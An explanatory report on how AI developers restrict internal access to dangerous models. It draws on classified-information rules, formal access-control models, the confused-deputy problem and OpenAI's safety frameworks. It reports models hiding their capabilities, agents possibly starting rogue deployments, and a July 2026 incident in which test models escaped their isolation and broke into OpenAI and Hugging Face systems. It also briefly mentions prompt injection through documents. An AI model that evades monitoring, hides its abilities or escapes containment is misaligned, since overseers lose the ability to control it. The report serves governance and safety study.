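# How technology companies restrict internal access to dangerous AI models

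## What companies restrict, from whom, and why

Companies that build advanced AI models restrict who may use them inside the company as well as outside it. Employees use a new model before customers can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it. Some models have dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair the software or attack it. The company therefore has to decide which employees, products and automated programs may use the model, and in what form. A small firm with one product can settle this in a meeting, but the decision is harder to make and much harder to enforce at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each run many products.

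### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, severity of risk or the computation spent on training, and finds no agreement among them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computation, and adds that whether a model counts as frontier also depends on the tools and permissions around it. A model that seemed harmless in a chat window may therefore need tighter control once somebody connects it to the company's servers.

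A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them can use the model without the company's safeguards. Most users have only inference access, which lets them send the model requests and receive its outputs while the weights stay on the company's machines.

Companies also make variants of their models. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further for a particular purpose. A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals of harmful requests. Developers keep helpful-only versions for research that refusals would hinder, and Stix and colleagues point out that an internal application built on one gives its users abilities that the public version lacks.

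Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that "exclusively" leaves out a publicly sold model that also does safety-critical work inside the company. It instead defines an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, model evaluation, generating training data or maintaining development infrastructure. This definition leaves out an unreleased model that a conglomerate's advertising team uses to sort customers. For questions of access, it works better to define internal deployment as making a model available for use inside the company that developed it, regardless of who else has access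 or what the task is.

### Forms of access

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions*, use the term "access style" for the way in which a developer lets someone use a model. Ordered by how much power they give over the model, the main forms are these:

1. Copying the weights. The holder can run the model anywhere, train it further, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into other software and pass it on.
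2. Training or fine-tuning. The person can change how the model behaves, and may be able to train away its refusals, but the result can stay on machines that the company controls. This does not require holding the weights: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model that users could fine-tune through an online interface.
3. Unguarded inference. The person can put any request to a helpful-only model, or to an ordinary model with its filters off, and can often rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request.
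4. Guarded inference. The same person now meets a model trained to refuse some requests, behind content filters, usage limits and logs. Paying customers who connect their own software to a model usually have this form.
5. Use through a finished product. The person sees a search box or a writing assistant. The company has already chosen the instructions and the tools, and the user can do only what the feature allows.

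Developers lose the most control when they let others download a model instead of hosting it themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. Kembery and Reed therefore want companies to be most careful about granting access that they cannot later revoke.

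This order does not always match the level of danger. A researcher who questions a helpful-only model on an isolated machine can do less immediate damage than a guarded model with permission to change live software. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts an external chatbot, which cannot run code on the company's servers, with an internal research system, which might read private code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. A company has to decide separately what a person may do with a model and what the model itself may access or change.

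Kembery and Reed suggest that companies record access decisions in a grid, with access styles as columns and user groups as rows. Their example has rows for governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public, but none for the company's own staff. They judged even companies' decisions about outsiders' access to be "ad hoc, opaque", so the omission probably reflects the state of the discussion in 2024.

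### Five harms

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. The paper argues that testing a powerful AI model just before release is not enough, because merely possessing or using it inside the company can endanger the public. Car manufacturers can run crash tests just before sale because the tests protect the people who will ride in the car.

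METR notes that a company can end misuse through a public service by withdrawing the service, but that model weights can be stolen once they exist, even if nobody is using the model. In one insider case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential information while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to prosecutors. He was convicted in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft verdicts stood, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The files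 described the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. The case is good evidence that an employee could carry valuable AI secrets out of Google, but only indirect evidence about weights, which are far larger and which a company may guard differently.

Staff can also do harm without stealing anything. Stix and colleagues imagine a rogue employee who uses an internal model for private ends, or who tampers with training data so that a hidden flaw passes from one generation of models to the next. Kwon and Casper add a careless employee whose badly written system prompt accidentally causes a model to behave harmfully. These cases are hypothetical, and the closest real event that Stix and colleagues cite is mild, but it shows that someone with permission to edit a system prompt can change a model's behavior with a few lines of text. For a time, the system prompt of Grok 3, the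 chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

A third harm arises when a product team gives the public access to a model before anyone responsible has reviewed it. Microsoft said in a 2023 statement that it and OpenAI had run a joint Deployment Safety Board since 2021 to review sufficiently capable models before their first release or their use in further products. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, treats the investigation as confirming an anecdote already in circulation. Microsoft's statement lists GPT-4 among the models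 the board reviewed. Both accounts can be true if the test came before the review.

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. An agent working under an employee's account can read and change whatever the account can, quickly and at any hour. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them hard to shut down.

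The last harm is exclusive use by a few people, and restricting access to prevent the other four can make it worse. Removing people from an access list reduces the number who could steal or misuse the model, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice what the remaining users are doing with it. METR doubts that society wants a handful of individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Stix and colleagues describe access ranging from the whole company, through selected teams, to the chief executive alone, and they expect little meaningful oversight when very few people have access. Whether a shorter list is safer therefore depends on who is left on it and who can see what they do.

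### What a multi-product company adds

When several product teams use one shared model service, a single permission on the service can extend to every product that uses it. The model also gains access to the products' data and code. Stix and colleagues report that Meta used TestGen-LLM, an internal tool that writes software tests, on both Instagram and Facebook. Kwon and Casper worry more about personal data. They say a company that owns a social network could let an unreleased model study users' behaviour to hold their attention, without outsiders knowing.

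Many teams can release models, and those that rarely do may not know the current rules. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published the weights of a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them within hours because they had missed a toxicity test that Microsoft required. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, they said they had released nothing for months and did not know the new process. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had by then downloaded the model and reposted it elsewhere. Missing a toxicity test is much less serious than leaking a cyberweapon, but the company could not get the weights back, even though it had a rule in place and the team meant no harm.

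Affiliated firms are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's investor, its cloud host and a seller of its technology, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. A Wall Street Journal report from the same year, which Lokmat Times carried in an agency version, said that a few teams inside Microsoft could access the code and weights of OpenAI's models but most could not, although Microsoft licensed those models for Bing, Azure, Office and Windows. Microsoft's use of an unreleased OpenAI model fits neither definition of internal deployment because Microsoft did not develop the model, even though the model has not been released to the public. When one firm acquires another, someone also has to decide when the acquired firm's staff start to count as insiders.

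Contractors may work alongside employees but under different terms. Stix and colleagues observe that when a company opens a model to everyone, whether that includes contractors depends on their contracts and confidentiality agreements. Cloud customers are outsiders, but they run their own software on the company's machines, and the division that sells them a model may not be the one that tested it.

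### Danger, cost and secrecy

A company may restrict its own staff's access to a model for reasons unrelated to harm. Large models are expensive to run, so a team may have a quota. The company may also want to keep the model's abilities secret from rivals. Stix and colleagues describe a commercial reason to keep the strongest models off the market, which is that a developer might gain more by using such a model to automate its own AI research than by selling it, and competitors can't use a model they can't buy. Commercial pressure can also favor looser access, which Kembery and Reed note may bring in more customers even where it also helps malicious ones.

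These motives can produce restrictions that look the same from outside but should respond differently when circumstances change. A limit set for cost should loosen as computing gets cheaper, and secrecy matters much less once a model is released. A limit set because of danger should cover every model with the dangerous ability, including fine-tuned versions, and should stay on the helpful-only version after the guarded one goes on sale. A company's use of confidentiality agreements can also help distinguish its motives, because they may be enough to protect a trade secret but do little to stop an employee who wants to use the model for an attack. The public evidence doesn't show which motive lay behind Microsoft's restriction of OpenAI's weights in 2023. The weights were dangerous to lose and were also OpenAI's main commercial asset.

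Mixed motives also partly explain why companies say little about internal access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the fear that competitors will learn how a company works from the fear that attackers or misaligned models will learn how to get around its safeguards. They add a less respectable reason, that disclosure might reveal weak internal practices. For most of these concerns, they recommend giving the public a general summary and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the details.

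The concrete internal practices that Charnock and colleagues cite, such as monitoring coding agents or testing a model before wide staff use, come largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are primarily AI laboratories. Conglomerates have so far disclosed much less. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to internal models and non-public information for its 2026 risk report. But METR let companies redact or anonymise what concerned them and avoided inviting comparisons between them, so its general findings don't describe the specific rules at Google or Meta. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the four participants, and because METR allowed any company to withdraw silently, their absence doesn't show whether they declined.

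## Need-to-know rules and what changes when the secret is a model

Governments had rules for sharing dangerous secrets among thousands of employees long before anyone built a frontier model. In the 1970s, computer scientists expressed some of these rules mathematically, and access systems still rely on many of the results. The rules are a sensible starting point for restricting access to a model, but they were designed for secrets that people read.

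### Clearance and need-to-know

Access to classified information depends on both clearance and need-to-know. A clearance means an agency has investigated a person and trusts them with information up to a certain level. Need-to-know means the person's current task requires that particular information. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) describes how the US military combined the two. Its levels were unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Some subjects, such as nuclear weapons, could also form a compartment that required an additional clearance, and anyone reading a document in two compartments needed the clearances for both.

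Levels and compartments are mandatory controls, which nobody may waive for a colleague. Need-to-know within them is discretionary, because whoever holds the document decides whether the next person needs it. Some documents also carry a caveat requiring the originator's approval for any further distribution, a condition an AI developer might want to attach to a model it lends to a partner.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, applied need-to-know on an industrial scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know everything the job required and nothing more. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operators adjusted the dials of machines that enriched uranium without knowing what the machines made. Los Alamos applied the rule less strictly. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss the bomb's design at regular meetings despite Groves's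 reservations. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. He had a clearance and needed much of that information for his work, so even a strict application of the rule would have stopped only part of the leak.

Present-day US programmes work much the same way. A special access programme keeps its own list of members, and a top-secret clearance does not put anyone on it. Security officers brief people when they join and debrief them when they leave. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set uniform rules for classified information. As The IT Law Wiki summarises them, a person must show the agency that they are eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. Agencies can waive the last condition for former presidents, some former officials and historical researchers, but not for serving officials of any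 rank.

### Dangerous biological agents

US rules for dangerous germs and toxins are a closer comparison in one respect, because they restrict something that can do harm by itself. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run. Each person who will have access also needs separate government approval, which lasts at most three years. Before approval, the FBI checks for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterward.

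The rules count people as having access if they could get hold of the agent, even if they never touch it. A cleaner or repair worker without approval therefore needs a continuous escort wherever they could get hold of it. A company that applied this definition to a model would have to count every employee and program whose account could reach it, which could be far more than the number that had used it.

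Stix and colleagues reviewed several safety-critical industries and considered biological agents among the most similar to AI, because harm can spread fast, widely and irreversibly. They repeatedly found limits on internal access, and they recommend that AI companies set tiers of access based on need and possibly security clearance. Physical controls used in laboratories, such as locked freezers and escorts for visitors, apply less well to AI because thousands of employees can use a model at once without entering the building where it runs. The government also vets the people who handle biological agents, whereas an AI company that copied only the access tiers would still be vetting its own staff.

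### The rules in formal terms

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the fewest permissions the job requires. They give the military's need-to-know rule as an example. The principle is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a permission. They also say that a system should deny access by default, because staff quickly notice a mistaken refusal but may never notice a mistaken grant.

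Least privilege doesn't specify who needs what. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave an exact rule for labelled information. Every person and every object has a level, L, and a set of compartments, C. A person may read an object only if

L(person) ≥ L(object) and C(person) ⊇ C(object).

The symbol ⊇ means that the person's compartments include all of the object's. Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts with no forbidden access, keeps its labels fixed and applies this test to every new access, it will never allow a forbidden access. Their proof is that each step adds only permitted accesses to a secure state, so the next state is also secure.

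This "no reading up" rule can't stop a cleared person, or a program they run, from copying a secret into an unprotected file. Landwehr gives the example of a program that displays a document and also makes a hidden copy for the program's author. The person running it is allowed to read the document, so the program doesn't break the rule. The model also needs a "no writing down" rule. In the version Landwehr finds most succinct, a program may change one object in a way that depends on another only if the changed object's label is at least as high as the other's. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, exempted trustworthy programs from this rule, but only after someone had demonstrated that they would not cause the leaks it is meant to prevent. Landwehr complains that the model gives little guidance on which programs deserve that trust.

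A different kind of rule depends on what a person has already seen. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* models an analyst who advises competing firms. A new analyst may open any client's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still open a bank's but can never open Oil Company B's. A second rule, on writing, stops the analyst from copying Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B might read them.

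Brewer and Nash argued that Bell–LaPadula labels can't express this policy because they don't record past access. If an analyst falls ill and a manager wants to reassign her files, the labels don't show whether the new analyst has already seen a competitor's. Sandhu disagreed in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992), showing that labels can express the policy if the system distinguishes a person from the programs running for that person. Either version would suit a cloud company that hosts unreleased models for two rival developers, since an engineer who had worked on one developer's models could not then work on the other's. The policy also sets a minimum number of staff. If a conflict group contains five clients, the firm needs at least five analysts to serve them all, and more if several analysts choose the same client.

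Companies must also decide how to record permissions. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a job role and assigns people to it. Every "security researcher" might be able to query a cyber model, for example. Under attribute-based access control, the system evaluates facts about the person, the object and the circumstances at each request. It might require recent training, a company laptop and an open project that needs the model. Saltzer and Schroeder gave an early example of such a condition, a file that people may open only on weekdays between nine and four.

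Roles are easier to list and audit, but they suit need-to-know poorly because a security researcher keeps the role after the project ends. Attributes can expire with the project if somebody keeps the project records accurate, but they make it harder to say in advance who can reach a given model, because access changes with the circumstances. Under either method, an auditor must find out who can change the permissions as well as who holds them now. Landwehr reports a proof that, for arbitrary rules about changing permissions, no general procedure can determine whether a person could ever acquire a particular permission. For some simple sets of rules, this is easy to determine, which is a good reason to keep the rules simple.

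### A worked example

Suppose a company uses the levels Low and High and has compartments for cyber and bio. One of its models finds software flaws and is labeled (High, {cyber}). The table applies the reading rule to three employees and the writing rule to a product.

| Who or what receives the information | Label | Level high enough? | Holds the cyber compartment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
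| Security researcher | (High, {cyber}) | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Biology researcher | (High, {bio}) | Yes | No | Refused |
| Senior executive with no compartments | (High, {}) | Yes | No | Refused |
| Writing assistant that trains on the model's outputs | (Low, {}) | No | No | Refused unless a review approves the transfer |

The biology researcher has the same level as the security researcher, but the system refuses the request because {bio} does not include {cyber}. The executive's seniority makes no difference.

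The security researcher may query the model and save its answers, and may also have permission to train the writing assistant. If the researcher trains the assistant on those answers, no step breaks the reading rule, but a Low object changes in a way that depends on a High one. Some of the model's skill at finding flaws may pass to the assistant and become available to everyone who uses it. The company can label the assistant (High, {cyber}), which would make it useless as a mass product, or it can ask reviewers to test the assistant and approve the transfer. The reviewers then have the role of Bell's trusted programs, and safety depends on their judgement.

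Information may move upwards freely, so the company can train the High model on Low documents. If it also uses material labelled (Low, {bio}), the resulting model should carry the label (High, {bio, cyber}).

### Where the analogy fails

Two people with identical permissions may obtain very different things from a model, because its answers depend on what they ask, whereas a document has the same contents for every reader. Bell and LaPadula's later work included permission to run a program without reading or changing it, which is close to inference access. Landwehr notes that system builders rarely used this permission, perhaps because few systems could enforce it. Giving someone this permission for a model protects the weights but still lets them use its dangerous abilities, which are what a misuser wants.

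The company can add filters that block dangerous answers, but a person might get around them by dividing a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless. Databases have had a similar problem for decades. Landwehr cites studies of databases that hide individual records and release only statistics such as averages. Users could often work out the hidden values by choosing their queries carefully. This is a reason to examine a person's requests together, though it doesn't prove that filters on models must fail. A log that records only who used the model and when won't show what they learned.

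The formal rules also assume that someone can label the object correctly before others use it. The author of a document knows what is in it, but an AI developer has to discover a model's abilities by testing, and may find more of them after hundreds of employees have started using it. The labels of the training data are little help, because unclassified items can become secret when combined, which Landwehr calls the aggregation problem. For example, a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon" may each be unclassified but be top secret together. Similarly, a model trained entirely on public text can acquire an ability that deserves the highest label.

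Raising a model's label after people have started using it is awkward. In a revised version of their theorem, Bell and LaPadula showed that a system stays secure if it raises people's clearances or lowers objects' labels during use. They suspected that the opposite changes would cause severe practical problems. If a company moves a model from Low to High, every Low employee with an open session immediately has forbidden access. Saltzer and Schroeder note that letting people finish may be unacceptable if the material is sensitive, while cutting them off may badly disrupt their work. Even if the company closes the sessions, employees will still know the answers they have already received.

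This gives a company a reason to start a new model at a high label and lower it as test results arrive, but the theorem does not guarantee that lowering it is wise. McLean (1987) discusses a hypothetical System Z, which responds to any request by lowering every label to the lowest level and then granting access. Every access satisfies the formula, but nothing remains secret. A company that relabelled a model whenever a product team wanted it would be doing something similar, so the decision to change a label needs at least as much protection as the model. McLean still considered a ban on all label changes too restrictive.

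Outputs cause the most trouble in daily use, because every answer is writing that depends on the model. Under a strict reading of the rule on writing down, if an engineer asks the (High, {cyber}) model to correct a typing error, the corrected sentence becomes (High, {cyber}) too. An early military system called ADEPT-50 used a similar rule, giving each new file the highest level and all the compartments that the user's session had touched. Landwehr warns that such a rule labels too much material too highly, so staff get used to lowering labels and real mistakes become harder to spot.

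Exempting all outputs would be simpler, but it would let the dangerous ability leave the compartment one answer at a time. A company could instead treat outputs according to their content and use, although someone would have to sort them. A corrected sentence could leave freely, working attack code could keep the cyber label, and any large collection of outputs intended for training could go to review. Landwehr doubted in 1981 that a program could ever remove the secrets from arbitrary text, although he expected automatic methods to work on highly formatted material. Language models can now read arbitrary text, but a company that uses one to sort outputs is relying on it to classify them correctly in order to contain the restricted model.

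### The confused deputy

All the rules so far compare a label with the permissions of whoever makes a request. This comparison goes wrong when a program with broad permissions acts for a user who has few. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computing time in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records.

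Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became dangerous when someone widened the compiler's permissions for an unrelated purpose.

A company could repeat the mistake with an internal AI assistant. Suppose the assistant has its own account, which can query the (High, {cyber}) model and read all of the company's code. A marketing analyst who is not allowed to do either asks the assistant to look for weaknesses in the payment system. If the model service checks only the assistant's account, the request succeeds. The analyst does not have to be malicious or even know that a restricted model exists.

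Hardy's solution was to have each request include the permission it needs. The user would give the compiler a capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would use the user's ticket for debugging information and its own for statistics. This worked because a programmer could specify in the code which ticket each operation should use. A language model receives its company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document it opens as one stream of text. It may follow a command that an outsider has hidden in the document, so ordinary software outside the model has to choose the ticket for each operation.

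A simpler safeguard is to allow an action only if both the user and the program have permission for it. Brewer and Nash included this condition in an extension of their policy. ADEPT-50 had a version of it in the 1960s, giving each job the lower of the user's and the terminal's levels and only the compartments they shared. Under this rule, the assistant would drop to the analyst's (Low, {}) for that request and could not use the restricted model. An agent running overnight with no user present would need a named owner whose permissions limit its own.

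Neither safeguard helps if the secret is already in the assistant's weights. A company might fine-tune the assistant on restricted security reports and then offer it to all staff. The assistant could repeat the reports without opening a file, so there would be no request for the access system to refuse. Such an assistant needs a label that covers everything it was trained on, and only employees who satisfy that label should be able to use it.

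## How company safety frameworks set who may use a model internally

The rules described so far work only if somebody has labeled the model correctly. AI developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they grade their models, name dangerous abilities, and list the safeguards each level of ability requires. A capability threshold is the level at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

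METR lists nine elements that recur across these policies, such as thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment. None of the nine is a rule on which employees may use a model, though individual frameworks can contain one, as Meta's did in 2025. To learn how a company decides on internal access, a reader mostly has to piece together its provisions on testing, security and release.

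### From a test result to an access decision

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new laws on frontier models. Its threshold for harm is lower and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. When it published the second framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the first "remains the foundation" of its approach.

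The process starts with choosing what to test for. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, the company can measure it, existing tools could not already do the same damage, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, approves the account of how each ability could lead to harm.

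Staff then test the model during development and before deployment. They begin with automated tests that they can easily repeat for every new model, and may add attacks by human experts or trials by outside evaluators. OpenAI treats a single round of results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better tools or prompting may later improve its performance. A model might also hide what it can do. If staff can't overcome that, under the *Preparedness Framework* they assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

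The company then compares the evidence with the threshold. This takes judgement, because no single score determines whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI describes making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not show that the model was under it.

Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, is the best public example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 7 August, OpenAI announced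 that it could not rule out the highest cybersecurity rating for Astra, and it tightened internal controls. Its staff therefore lost some access before the company announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that rating.

The rating determines the minimum safeguards. Staff describe the model's abilities in one report and the planned protections in another. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership. Leadership may reject the advice, so the group cannot stop a model on its own. A safety committee of the board oversees leadership's decision.

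OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows approval of a model for further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI must write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. The framework does not specify who decides whether a particular team or employee gets the model. It allows only "authorized personnel" interface access to an unreleased model's parameters, and requires usage limits, monitoring and regular reviews of permissions. It does not specify job roles, a maximum number of people or acceptable purposes.

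The last step is to review the decision. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI has committed to reassessing the risk when further training materially changes a model's abilities, when the model's use or its connections to OpenAI's systems materially increase the risk, or after a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update its published report. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception makes sense for customers who will move to the new model, but it suits internal use less well because a company's own programs may keep using the old one.

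### High and Critical capability

The *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while one with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model has High capability if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. It has Critical capability if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

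In outline, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at High, and during development as well at Critical. The details are less tidy, and they matter for staff access:

- At High in any area, the company must have security controls during development, such as protection for the weights.
- At High in cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's reason is that a model able to get past its monitoring could stop the company from tracking every other risk.
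- At High in biology and chemistry, safeguards against misuse become compulsory before external deployment. The corresponding list has no such requirement for staff use.
- At Critical in any area, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This threshold describes use inside the company and assumes that every researcher has the model. Yet the only safeguard listed at that level is security, and the framework does not address whether every researcher should have access.

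The *Frontier Governance Framework* did little to fill this gap. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Deliberate misuse of an unreleased model by an employee is a different risk, which the framework's security measures address by screening staff, monitoring for unusual activity and limiting access to authorised personnel. But the document doesn't make clear whether OpenAI assesses what such an employee could do with the model's answers.

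Astra was the first test of the Critical rules. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing only those internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls. These controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

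This was narrower than the halt in the 2025 text. The two are compatible if OpenAI had by then specified controls that met a Critical standard, or if the duty to halt began only with the formal rating on 1 September. In its August and September announcements, the company lists many controls for Astra but doesn't identify a general Critical standard or say when it adopted one. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the rating. A Critical rating led to several weeks of partial restrictions, followed by a general release that reserved the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for selected users.

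### What changed in August 2026

The suspicion about Astra came during the aftermath of a serious failure that did not involve Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. That model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity.

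*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Any system that assigns safeguards according to expected ability has this weakness, because an estimate that is too low also removes the monitoring that might have corrected it.

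OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Press reports called it a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework*, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said that OpenAI considered the original obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI itself promised to "evolve" the framework, and the changes it said it had already made were to its working practices.

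The most important change was a lower threshold for monitoring. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, which were staff use of frontier models and the main reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Sol was rated High, so a model no longer has to be rated Critical before this safeguard applies during its development. For Astra, OpenAI went further and monitored every use with tools.

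OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI also restricted what a model can reach. It isolated risky work more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back standing privileges, the permissions that an account keeps even when no task needs them. These changes applied the principle of least privilege to research systems after an incident had shown the consequences of neglecting it.

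OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* since then. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said that the company was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. In November OpenAI described a process with safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that models for staff now have the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as the public versions. That closes the gap in the 2025 list for biology, at least for ordinary staff use. But a company can change a practice more quietly than a published commitment, so outsiders have less to hold OpenAI to until it adds these measures to the framework.

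### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in (summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

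The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the arrangement. Both say separate senior people are in charge of areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and leadership made the decisions, and the group still existed in November 2026. The Next Web therefore overstates the former power of a named team when it argues that the team used to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and that people inside the teams shipping the product now decide. The stronger concern is that no single team now sees all the risks together. The *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model combining hacking skill with the ability to work unsupervised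 could undermine the controls on everything else, and a cybersecurity specialist and a self-improvement specialist might each see only half of that problem.

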